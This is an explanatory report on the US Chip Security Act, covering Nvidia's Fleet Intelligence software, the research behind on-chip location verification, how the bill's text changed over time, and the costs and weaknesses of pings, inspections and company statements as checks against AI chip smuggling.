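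Fleet Intelligence could help more with a company like Megaspeed, which would fall under the new requirement as a neocloud outside the United States. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites reportedly found the equivalent of about 50,000 fewer GPUs than Megaspeed had imported, although Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". If the agent ran on every server, Nvidia could compare the serial numbers reported each day with its shipping records and ask about any missing GPUs. For Blackwell chips, an inspector could also request an attestation on the spot.

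None of this would reveal who was using the chips. A neocloud can rent its servers to a different customer without moving them, and every location-related reading would stay the same. BIS rules that took effect on 19 November are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the export controls by renting servers, and Nvidia has said it will apply them worldwide. Enforcing the rules will require checking customers, which Fleet Intelligence was not built to do.

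### Who sees the data

The agent sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the customer views it through an Nvidia account. But Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. This may be because customers can run the agent without connecting it to Nvidia, since Nvidia's *Architecture* describes sending data to a remote service as optional. A neocloud that ran the agent this way would have an inventory of its chips, but nobody outside the company would be monitoring that inventory.

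BIS appears to get its information through audits rather than a live feed. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their equipment when BIS audits them. An auditor might therefore see data that the customer chose and prepared. The early manual let customers set how long the service kept their data, with a default of 365 days. That may be too short, since investigating a shell company can take years.

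Honest customers have a different reason to worry, because a supplier could learn a good deal about their business from the data that Fleet Intelligence collects. The check that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024 would show only roughly where a chip was. Fleet Intelligence also collects many readings on what the chip is doing, including how busy each GPU is, how much data it exchanges with its neighbours, and which number formats it is calculating in. Nvidia says some of these readings help engineers analyse the training and running of AI models, though they do not include the models or their data.

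Operators can stop the agent from sending performance readings while leaving the inventory and attestation on. If Nvidia allows that under the new requirement, a neocloud could prove which chips it has without revealing how it uses them. Nvidia has not published the settings that neoclouds will have to use.

### Has anyone independent tested it?

No independent test of how well Fleet Intelligence locates chips appears to be public. In Nvidia's May announcement, Lambda's chief scientist, Chuan Li, praised the service for catching faults and giving early warning of failures, not for locating chips. His praise is useful evidence about maintenance, though Lambda is a customer and had reason to want the tool to work.

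Outsiders can inspect the agent's code, and a capable security researcher could learn from it how easily someone might send false reports. They cannot inspect the service that receives those reports, where Nvidia would have to estimate any location. To test that service, they would need Nvidia to estimate the positions of machines whose locations it did not know, including some whose operators were trying to mislead it.

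## How did the research reach Congress?

Brass and Aarne published their IAPS paper on location verification in May 2024, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act a year later. In between, the idea appeared in more think-tank papers and then in a congressional committee's recommendations. The documents show this sequence clearly, but much less about who passed the idea to whom. Congress also had other reasons to act, above all the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

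### What BIS asked in 2023

The earliest official document in this history is the October 2023 chip rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public seven questions. In the second question, BIS asked for hardware features that could qualify chips for an exemption. It wanted these features to stop large numbers of controlled chips from working together to train dangerous AI models.

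BIS gave the example of a manufacturer that might sell a set of up to 256 accelerators with fast connections to each other, but limit traffic into or out of the set to 1 gigabyte per second. The devices could identify each other by their cryptographic signatures, and each would keep its private key in tamper-proof hardware. BIS wanted to know how long such a product would take to reach the market, what it would cost and whether anyone would buy it.

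BIS's example is very close to the fixed set in the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, who were responding to BIS's question, as their subtitle shows. But BIS published the example almost three months before the paper came out, and did not say where it got the idea. Researchers may have suggested it privately, or officials may have thought of it themselves.

The question is good evidence that the government's interest in hardware features encouraged the research. It is weak evidence about the origin of the Chip Security Act, because the Act is about where a chip is rather than how many chips work together, and the question does not mention location.

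Groups outside industry had few other ways to reach BIS. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) pointed out in *FLI Response to BIS* that companies could regularly comment on export rules through official channels, but that it was unclear whether civil society groups could. The Semiconductor Industry Association also commented this time, in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024).

Chaudhry and Klein described a prototype that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had built with Mithril Security, a startup. It let the owner of an AI model lease it to a customer who could run it on their own machines but not copy it. The owner could measure the customer's use and switch the model off remotely. The prototype ran on ordinary Intel processors, and Chaudhry and Klein said it was not necessarily ready for use. They asked BIS to consider requiring stronger security hardware in advanced chips, but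 they did not propose location checks either.

### A small circle of authors

In December 2024, CNAS quoted the BIS question as a sign that better-secured chips could avoid new restrictions. By then, its researchers had listed location verification first among their example mechanisms. They also wrote that some members of Congress were interested in giving chipmakers incentives to build such features. So at least a few lawmakers knew about hardware mechanisms about five months before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

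Much of the work came from a few people. Onni Aarne co-wrote CNAS's first report on chip security and the IAPS paper on location. Tim Fist co-wrote that CNAS report and the December paper, then estimated the scale of smuggling with Erich Grunewald of IAPS. Gabriel Kulp, first author of the RAND paper, later worked on the paper by O'Gara and colleagues with James Petrie, who had designed a firmware-based operating licence. Journalists went to the same people for expert comment. In its article on the bill, Transformer relied on Grunewald to explain smuggling and timed signals, and on Petrie, by then at FLI, for the claim that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key.

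The papers' bylines show the shared authorship, which helps explain how the idea spread so quickly between institutions. The overlap also means that an official who read papers from CNAS, IAPS and RAND was getting fewer than three independent opinions.

The unsigned design note that builds on the IAPS paper turns the research into a practical plan with seven steps, from renting landmark servers to repeating the checks. Seven professors gave interviews for the note, including AbdelRahman Abdou and Katharina Kohls, whose timing methods it discusses. According to the note, none of the seven wrote it, and it should not be taken as a statement of their views.

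The note cites both CNAS reports, so it dates from December 2024 or later. It covers the questions a legislator's staff would probably ask, such as what chip owners would have to do and how a smuggler might cheat, but it does not mention a bill or name an intended reader. The note shows that the research was specific enough by then to support legislation, but not that anyone in Congress used it.

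### DeepSeek and the House Select Committee

DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed the American AI industry in January 2025. Chip controls were meant to hold Chinese developers back, so people asked how the company had got its hardware. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, partly blamed the way the government had implemented earlier controls. It concluded that the controls could still work if the government prevented large-scale smuggling and kept the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC from supplying a viable alternative.

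*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2025, is the most important document that preceded the bill. It cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, including 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The H20s and H800s make up two-thirds of the estimated total. Nvidia had designed both chips to comply with earlier export rules, and a location check would not have stopped it from selling them to China legally.

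The committee's better evidence of smuggling came from Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three people over chips allegedly meant for DeepSeek. The committee also noted that Singapore's share of Nvidia's reported sales had risen as China's fell, while chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. It presented these figures as a reason to ask questions. They might indicate diversion, but they could also mean that companies paid through Singapore for chips they used elsewhere.

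The House Select Committee on China recommended that BIS require on-chip location verification before licensing exports of restricted chips to any country with a high risk of diversion. This closely resembles the December CNAS paper, which suggested a presumption of denial for chips without the feature in certain countries. The committee's staff probably knew the research, but the link is unproven because the recommendation has no citation.

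The link between the committee's report and the bill is much stronger. Cotton introduced his bill about three weeks after the committee published its report on DeepSeek, and the House version followed on 15 May. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had released the report together, as the title of the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) shows. They had endorsed location verification in April, and the House bill they co-led in May required it.

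### The sponsors' own reasons

Representative Bill Foster needed less persuading than most legislators that the technology could work. Before entering politics, he was a physicist and designed several chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). "I know that we have the technical tools," he said when the House bill came out. He could have reached that view without a think tank's help. He has also said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking was possible.

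Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House version, said the country needed safeguards to keep its technological advantage. Cotton called keeping the chips from China "a national security issue". Four Republicans and four Democrats backed the House bill at its introduction, including the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee.

The researchers shared the sponsors' concern about China, but they also hoped that hardware features would help to govern dangerous AI models and let Washington relax some controls. In the statements that Reuters quoted, Huizenga and Foster mentioned neither of these aims and did not credit any research. The research may still have influenced them, since politicians rarely cite their reading in press statements.

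Events that month gave Congress another reason to act. Trump's administration had just rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have regulated the global flow of advanced chips, and had not announced a replacement. The same week the House bill appeared, Trump toured the Middle East and announced deals to send AI chips there, despite opposition from some in his own government. Legislators who worried about such sales but did not want to block them probably liked the idea of a location check, which would let exports continue while someone tracked the chips.

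### What the sponsors took and what they left

The sponsors chose one mechanism from the researchers' list and changed the terms on which companies would adopt it.

| What researchers proposed | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|
| Country-level location checks | Made them the core of the bill |
| Easier exports for chips that have the feature | Made the feature a condition of export |
| Timed signals as the best available method | Let companies choose the method |
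| Operating licences and limits on connections between chips | Left them to possible later requirements |
| Slower performance for chips that fail a check | Did not require it |

Location checks were the cheapest and quickest item on the list. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They estimated that the system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far more than Brass and Aarne's original estimate, but much less than the $120 million that the buyer in the Malaysian smuggling case wanted to spend on chips. The bill gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply. This fits the IAPS estimate for the firmware update but would be much too short for a new chip design, which typically takes two to three years.

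The biggest change was that chipmakers would be required to add security features rather than rewarded for doing so. CNAS had wanted to reward them, mainly by sparing them from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal, still took a similar approach. It would have let buyers in less trusted countries receive additional chips, up to an original limit of 1,700, if the government had certified those chips as highly secure. The proposal used the Biden rule's country tiers, so it lost its legal framework when the Trump administration rescinded that rule. A requirement was also simpler to write into law, but it gave Nvidia less reason to cooperate.

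The sponsors also moved responsibility from the chip's owner to its seller. In their IAPS paper, Brass and Aarne described a way for owners to make verifiable claims about a chip's location, and said this would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring. Under the bill, the exporting company has to know where the chip is and report signs of diversion. This arrangement suits American law better, because BIS can penalise an American exporter much more easily than a shell company in Malaysia. It also puts a duty on companies that may have lost contact with the chip several sales ago.

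The bill left out the power to slow or disable a chip, which was close to what the researchers had advised. The design note recommended such penalties only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. Leaving them out also reduced the political risk, since the sponsors could say their bill did not require a kill switch.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, two months after the bill appeared, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the plan called on the government to "explore" using location verification features, whether new or already present in advanced AI chips, to make sure that the chips were not in "countries of concern".

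The White House used the researchers' term, location verification, and accepted, as they had, that some of the necessary features might already exist. The line shows that the idea had reached the executive branch. By then, however, the term was also in the committee's report and in public debate about the bill, so officials could have picked it up from any of these sources.

The commitment was also limited, because "explore" does not require anyone to build or install anything, and the line does not endorse the Chip Security Act. In the same month, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 to China again. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards protecting American chip companies' market share. Location verification fitted this policy too, because an administration that wanted to sell more chips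 abroad could use it to answer critics who feared diversion.

### The groups that campaigned for the bill

Groups with quite different interests supported the bill. The CAIS Action Fund is linked to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, while the American Security Fund promotes American technological superiority. Other supporters included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

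The campaign drew heavily on the think tanks' work but tended to make uncertain findings sound firmer. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 but omits its range, which starts at 10,000. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written with the American Security Fund, states that smuggled chips provide "up to 40%" of China's AI training capability. That figure is the top of Grunewald and Fist's range; their median was 10 per cent. A May 2026 commentary from the Heritage Foundation treats all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case as the proceeds of smuggled chips.

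The CAIS Action Fund also used the Action Plan, under a heading that said Trump officials "demand action". The officials it quotes mostly confirm that smuggling is a problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that the cases his staff caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg". According to the campaign page, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that the administration was exploring location verification, which shows support for the idea but not for a law.

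Although the Center for AI Safety is known for its warnings about AI itself, the campaign page focuses on the Chinese military, the surveillance of Uyghurs and American chips in Russian weapons. These arguments could persuade members of Congress who had little interest in AI safety. The page also brings back part of the trade-off CNAS originally proposed, claiming that location checks would let American companies export more. On a separate page, the CAIS Action Fund responds to critics who feared spyware or a kill switch.

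Public information about funding is incomplete. GeoComply has the clearest financial interest, because it sells location checks and could gain customers if the bill became law. Its paper cites financial sanctions as a precedent, since the Treasury already expects online financial companies to know where their users are. The American Security Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby and generally does not have to publish its donors. The CAIS Action Fund's campaign page lists no funders.

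FLI answered the BIS request, paid attention to hardware security years before the bill, and employed Petrie when Transformer quoted him as an expert. It also funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, as the article discloses. This funding doesn't make Petrie's technical claim wrong, but it does mean the outlet and the expert are not entirely separate sources.

The GeoComply paper, the Heritage commentary and the CAIS page show how supporters used the research to promote the bill after its introduction, but they do not explain where the bill came from. The paper and the commentary date from 2026, when the bill already had dozens of sponsors. The CAIS page cites the Action Plan, so its current version is later than July 2025.

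### How much did the research matter?

DeepSeek explains why Congress wanted to act against smuggling in the spring of 2025, but not why it chose location verification. The Select Committee listed nine other measures, including more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers and reports from chipmakers on who was using their products. Location verification stood out because it had a name, a method, a cost estimate and a plausible claim that existing chips could do it. Researchers had supplied most of that by the time Cotton introduced his bill.

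The committee's wording is so close to CNAS's proposal that the research probably shaped the recommendation, directly or through someone who had read it. The idea could still have reached Congress another way, since Foster understood chips and tracking valuable exports is not an obscure idea. Drafts from congressional staff or a sponsor's own account could settle the question.

It is much harder to argue that the think tanks caused the bill. They had also recommended operating licences, limits on large clusters, public research funding and lighter controls for secure chips. If they had caused it, the bill's main requirement would probably have included more of these proposals. The sponsors instead took the part that addressed smuggling, could start soon and did not need Washington to relax its controls on China.

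## What does the Chip Security Act require?

The first version of the Chip Security Act would have required a location check on every advanced AI chip before export. Later versions would require a reliable way to tell whether a chip has illegally gone to China or another restricted country, and the Commerce Department could accept an inspection or an inventory as that method. Every version directs the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules that companies would have to follow.

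Congressional leaders had not released the bill's final wording by 4 December 2026, when Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the bill had undergone minimal changes. Two earlier texts are the best guide to the final wording. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a full replacement of the original text on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a revised version for the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June text is more recent, but negotiators may have worked from the committee's version.

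### The bills of May 2025

Senator Cotton's bill, S. 1705, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), is almost identical to the House bill, H.R. 3447, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have had to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered products before they could be exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country.

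Both bills covered chips in category 3A090 and computers in category 4A090. They also covered categories 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for products that meet the same performance limits but fall under other headings of the control list, as well as successor and substantially similar categories. Neither bill made exceptions based on what a chip was designed for, so a gaming card powerful enough to fall into one of these categories would also have needed a location check.

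Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered product would have had to report promptly to the head of BIS on obtaining credible information that the product was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The location requirement was not limited to China, so an exporter would also have had to report credible information that a server licensed for Malaysia was in Thailand.

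The bill would also have allowed, but not required, Commerce to check the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of where each one was and who was using it, and make licence holders supply the information.

The bills also ordered a study of further mechanisms, due within a year. It had to examine ways to prevent tampering, verify what work a chip was doing, and "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these appropriate, the government had to require them within two years of finishing the study. A remote off-switch for smuggled chips could therefore have become a legal requirement without another vote in Congress. Neither bill let Commerce waive any requirement. The main difference between the bills is that the Senate's gave the Secretary of Defense a part in the studies.

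### How the requirement changed

Most of the later features first appear in a draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It doubled the main deadline to a year and listed on-site audits and company certifications, alongside pings, as possible security mechanisms. But it still required mechanisms that "implement location verification", so it was unclear whether an audit alone would be enough. A version that Huizenga prepared the next month for that year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), had the same ambiguity. It was visibly unfinished, with a drafter's question still in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

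In March 2026, the committee dropped location verification from the main requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new wording. Commerce must require, "to the maximum extent practicable", that exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally sent them to a destination of concern. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the main clauses in full. ZDNet Korea reported the committee's waiver.

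| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | Reliable verification of illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce's rule must require reports of failed checks | Commerce's rule may require them |
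| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Making those mechanisms compulsory | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |
| Record of locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Waiver | None | If the rules could harm US competitiveness | Several conditions and 30 days' notice |

The duty to report changed more than the table shows. Under the May bills, a company had to report when it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the committee's text, it has to report when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This is a much lower threshold, because a slow connection or a blocked firewall could cause such a failure even when the chip is where it should be. The committee softened the requirement by allowing a reasonable time to verify or repair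 the mechanism before the report is due.

The June amendment narrowed the requirement in another respect, by defining a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names. A mechanism that rules out those countries would meet the requirement, even if it could not tell Malaysia from Thailand. This suits ping-based verification, but such a mechanism could miss the first leg of a smuggling route that runs through a third country.

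The June amendment also adds a study before the main requirement. Commerce would have to start the study on the day of enactment and report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms are effective, feasible and affordable. It would then have to impose the requirement only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in that report. Because the Secretary writes those recommendations, Commerce would largely decide what it is obliged to impose.

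The May bills let Commerce demand information for its record only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June text extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the product. This could help with chips that have passed through several resellers, if the resellers answer.

The June amendment also changed which products are covered. It keeps 3A090 and 4A090, adds 5A002.z, which covers encryption equipment that meets the AI-chip limits, and extends to "functionally equivalent" items. It excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centres, which would exempt the gaming card. It also exempts general-purpose processors and the chips in network switches. The requirements for security mechanisms are not meant to apply to a company that only manufactures chips, as TSMC does for Nvidia, although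 Commerce could still ask it for information for the record.

### Does every chip need a tracker?

News reports and politicians often describe the bill as a tracking requirement. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) mentions bills that would "require location trackers on some chips". Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wanted every exported chip to be "tagged" to show which country it ended up in. The day before the committee acted, *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, a group that backs the bill, still said that it required location verification before export.

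That was a fair summary of the May 2025 bills, except that "tracker" suggests a device, and software could have met the requirement. It does not fit the later texts. The June amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a company that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
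- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The amendment calls the company's statement an attestation, but it is unrelated to the signed messages that chips produce. The statement must come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The wording doesn't clearly apply that test to the other reliable bodies, which looks like an oversight.

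A data centre could therefore comply without location software if Commerce accepted an inventory or a company's statement. Commerce could still demand pings from some customers, because the amendment lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. Eastland said in December that the measure requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice of methods. Chips that stay in the United States need no mechanism.

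The requirement also applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip already running in a Malaysian data centre when the rule took effect could stay there without a mechanism until somebody moved it abroad or passed it to a new user.

### The kill-switch clause

Neither May 2025 bill mentioned kill switches or geofencing. The clause about them had been added by the July 2025 draft and was still in the August draft. The official text did not change until the committee replaced it in March 2026. ZDNet Korea reported that month that the bill did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off.

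Under the clause in the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a rule of construction, which governs how people may read the rest of the law. It would defeat any argument that the Act obliges Commerce to require a kill switch.

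The CAIS Action Fund goes further and says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, back doors and spyware, but the clause only makes clear that Congress has not ordered the Secretary to require a kill switch. It does not bar the Secretary from requiring one. The June amendment also lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms after a further study, which may cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A court might well decide that Congress did not mean such general words to allow what it had specifically declined to order. But the sponsors' texts do not contain a plain prohibition, though Congress could have written one.

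The same list of rules preserves Commerce's existing authority under the Export Control Reform Act. If that statute already allows BIS to require a disabling feature as a condition of an export licence, the clause would not remove that power. It also does not stop a chipmaker from choosing to build such a feature.

A compulsory kill switch looks less likely than it did under the first version of the bill. By August 2025, the drafters had removed the instruction to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips and the one about verifying a chip's work. The Secretary also no longer has to impose whatever the later studies find appropriate.

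The clause also covers cybersecurity, though it does not use the words "back door" or "spyware". The July draft said that the Act did not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June wording is "meaningfully undermine", which allows small weaknesses and lets Commerce decide which weaknesses count as small.

Under the 2025 version of a neighbouring rule, the Act did not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location check. Someone could have applied that term to a ping check, because it relies on a private key inside the chip. The June version refers instead to checks that require physical changes to hardware, so a software update that uses a key already in the chip is clearly permitted.

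### A server licensed for Malaysia

Suppose an American server maker sells a machine with eight Blackwell chips to a cloud company in Johor after the Act's rules have taken effect. Suppose also that Commerce has chosen pings for cloud companies in Malaysia and made reporting compulsory, although the June amendment would not require it to do either.

1. The server maker applies to BIS for an export licence, which BIS has required for Malaysia since November 2026. A chip security mechanism has to secure the server. The Act does not name the company that must set it up, so Commerce's rule would have to. Nvidia would probably supply the software, since it designed the chips and can vouch for their keys.
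2. The server leaves for Johor. Commerce may enter its location and user in a record, and may require Nvidia, the server maker, any distributor and whoever guards the data centre to provide the details.
3. For six months the chips answer a landmark server within a few milliseconds. Then they stop answering. Whoever the rule has made responsible gets a reasonable time to find out why. The cloud company may have changed its firewall or sent the machine for repair.
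4. If the check still can't confirm that the server is outside China, the responsible company reports this to BIS. It does not need evidence that the server is in China.
5. BIS may then verify the server's location and ownership in whatever way it considers appropriate, for instance by asking for an inventory or visiting the site. The Act does not oblige it to do either.

If the server has gone to Shanghai, it keeps working, because nothing in the Act would switch it off. Whoever sent it there without a licence has broken existing export controls. Breaking the Act's own rules, for example by failing to make a required report, also counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carries the same penalties.

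The result would be different if the cloud company had quietly sold the server to a firm in Bangkok. The May 2025 bills would have required a licence holder with credible information about the move to report it. Under the June amendment, the chips could keep passing the check, because a reply from Bangkok may arrive quickly enough to rule out China. The mechanism would not have to reveal the sale, even if the sale was illegal.

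### What Commerce would still have to decide

If the President signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce's first report would be due on 29 July 2027, its proposed rule on 27 September, and its final rule at the end of the year. Commerce would have 60 days after the report to turn the recommendations into a proposed rule, and 95 more to collect comments and finish it. The original 180-day deadline would have fallen on 29 June 2027, a month before the first report is due under the new timetable. Enhanced mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030. Rehman points out that these are the latest dates allowed, and wants Commerce to move much faster.

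Commerce's most important choice is which mechanism to apply to whom. It could require pings from small cloud companies in Southeast Asia and accept a yearly statement from a large American one, or it could accept inventories from everyone. The amendment ties this choice to national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, but sets no minimum for any country or type of customer.

Commerce would also have to set the standards that make a check meaningful. The Act requires "reliable" verification without giving an error rate. It does not specify how often "periodic" audits take place, or whether inspectors must arrive unannounced, an omission that Rehman criticises. For pings, Commerce would have to decide how many missed replies amount to a failure and how long an owner has to explain them. If every missed reply counted as a failure, BIS would receive many reports about chips that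 had never moved.

The record of chips would be optional under every version of the Act. This is a weakness, because unanswered pings are hard to interpret without one. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. Commerce could keep one without further permission from Congress, but a later Secretary could stop keeping it.

The proposed rule must explain how companies can comply in countries that restrict sending data abroad, and the amendment allows "novel or flexible approaches" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add to the list of destinations of concern. Commerce must keep revising the definition of covered products so that it includes only data-centre equipment.

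The Act keeps a little of the bargain that CNAS proposed in 2024. Commerce's reports must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have security mechanisms, and Commerce must develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. The August 2025 draft specified one incentive, faster licensing for products with improved mechanisms, but the June amendment specifies none. The amendment also does not require Commerce to act on its recommendations.

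Finally, the Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements. The July 2025 draft allowed this only after Commerce had tried a foreign direct product rule and found that too many uncontrolled foreign chips were still on the market. Such a rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The draft also required seven days' notice to Congress. The June amendment would require the Secretary to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with the foreign chips. Congress would receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before a waiver but would not have to approve the waiver.

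## How do pings, inspections and sworn statements compare?

The later texts of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept pings, audits or company statements, alone or in combination. Pings are the fastest, but they work only on chips that are installed and online. An inspector can look for a chip that is switched off or still in its crate, but may not arrive for months. A statement can cover every chip a company owns, but its reliability depends on the company.

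| Method | What it can cover | How soon it could reveal a diversion | How a smuggler might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Installed chips with a connection | Hours or days after replies stop or slow down | Keep the chip offline, or steal its key |
| On-site inspections | Any site that inspectors can enter | Often months | Dummy servers and moved labels |
| Video inspections | Any site where staff will carry a camera | Often months | Staged or AI-generated footage |
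| Company statements | Every chip the company reports | When the next statement is due | A false statement |

Avellar and Grunewald would use pings to find suspicious cases, then video or a visit to investigate them. They consider on-site inspections too labour-intensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. But in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald calls the cost of regular inspections negligible for goods as expensive as AI chips. The two views are compatible, because a programme could overwhelm a small agency and still be cheap for the companies that buy the chips.

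### What each method would cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a basic ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It supported this estimate with tentative prices for the landmark servers. At those prices, 48 servers would cost between $360,000 and $1.08 million over three years, so the servers alone could cost more than the estimate for the whole system.

The estimate seems to leave out most of the work around the servers. Chipmakers would have to write and maintain the software that answers the pings. Somebody would have to protect the landmarks, because an attacker who manipulated a third of them could shift a machine's apparent location by about 700 kilometres, according to research IAPS cites. Somebody would also have to keep the registry of chips and investigate those that failed the check, and IAPS left open whether that would be BIS or the chipmakers.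 Its researchers later estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a larger network.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspection visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. He treats this cost as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods.

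On these figures, pings are not clearly cheaper than inspections for a million chips. Their advantage grows with the number of chips, because the same landmarks could check ten million. Inspections for that many might cost $25 million a year, if the number of sites grew in proportion. Cost is still a weak reason to choose one method over the other, because both are very cheap compared with the hardware. Grunewald's $2.5 million is about 0.005 per cent of the price of a million chips, and even $12.5 million is 0.025 per cent.

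Sworn statements are the cheapest option, because a company that already keeps a good inventory could produce one for little more than the cost of staff time. The government would still have to pay for any checks on whether the statements were true.

The federal government's costs also look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates them at $1 million in 2026 and $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate covers the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. An average of $2 million a year would leave little for inspections after Commerce had written the rules and reports, so companies would presumably have to pay for most of the checking. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyse the mechanisms' possible costs, which could allow a better comparison.

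### Why inspectors should not call ahead

An announced inspection shows that a company can present the right number of convincing servers on a particular day. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the defendants used dummy servers and moved serial-number labels to prepare for inspections. A company with several data centres could also bring in real servers from another site. If inspectors might arrive at any time, the company has to keep up the deception at every site, which is much harder and more expensive.

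Inspectors should also choose the machines at random. Grunewald suggests they count the servers, compare the total with the records, and pick a few to examine closely. If the company chose the machines, it could show only the real ones.

Random inspections can still miss small sites. Grunewald's 95 per cent is an average over chips, and Grunewald assumes that inspectors go more often to sites with more of them. If inspectors chose sites strictly in proportion to size, the Malaysian shell company's 2,400 chips would make up 0.24 per cent of a million, and its site would have about a 64 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in the 420 visits over six months. Under a sensible plan, inspectors would visit new and little-known buyers more often than their size alone would justify.

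ChinaTalk's *How to enforce the chip ban* instead considers sampling individual chips, and estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The arithmetic is plausible if each inspection checks one randomly chosen chip. The chance of missing every diverted chip is (1 − *p*)<sup>5,000</sup>, where *p* is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted. This chance falls to 10 per cent when *p* is about 0.046 per cent, or 460 chips in a million. If smugglers had diverted only 50 in a million, the same sample could easily miss all of them.

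BIS would struggle to do this work itself. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls. At Grunewald's rate, every million AI chips would require 840 visits a year, more than half the number of checks BIS does now. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall.

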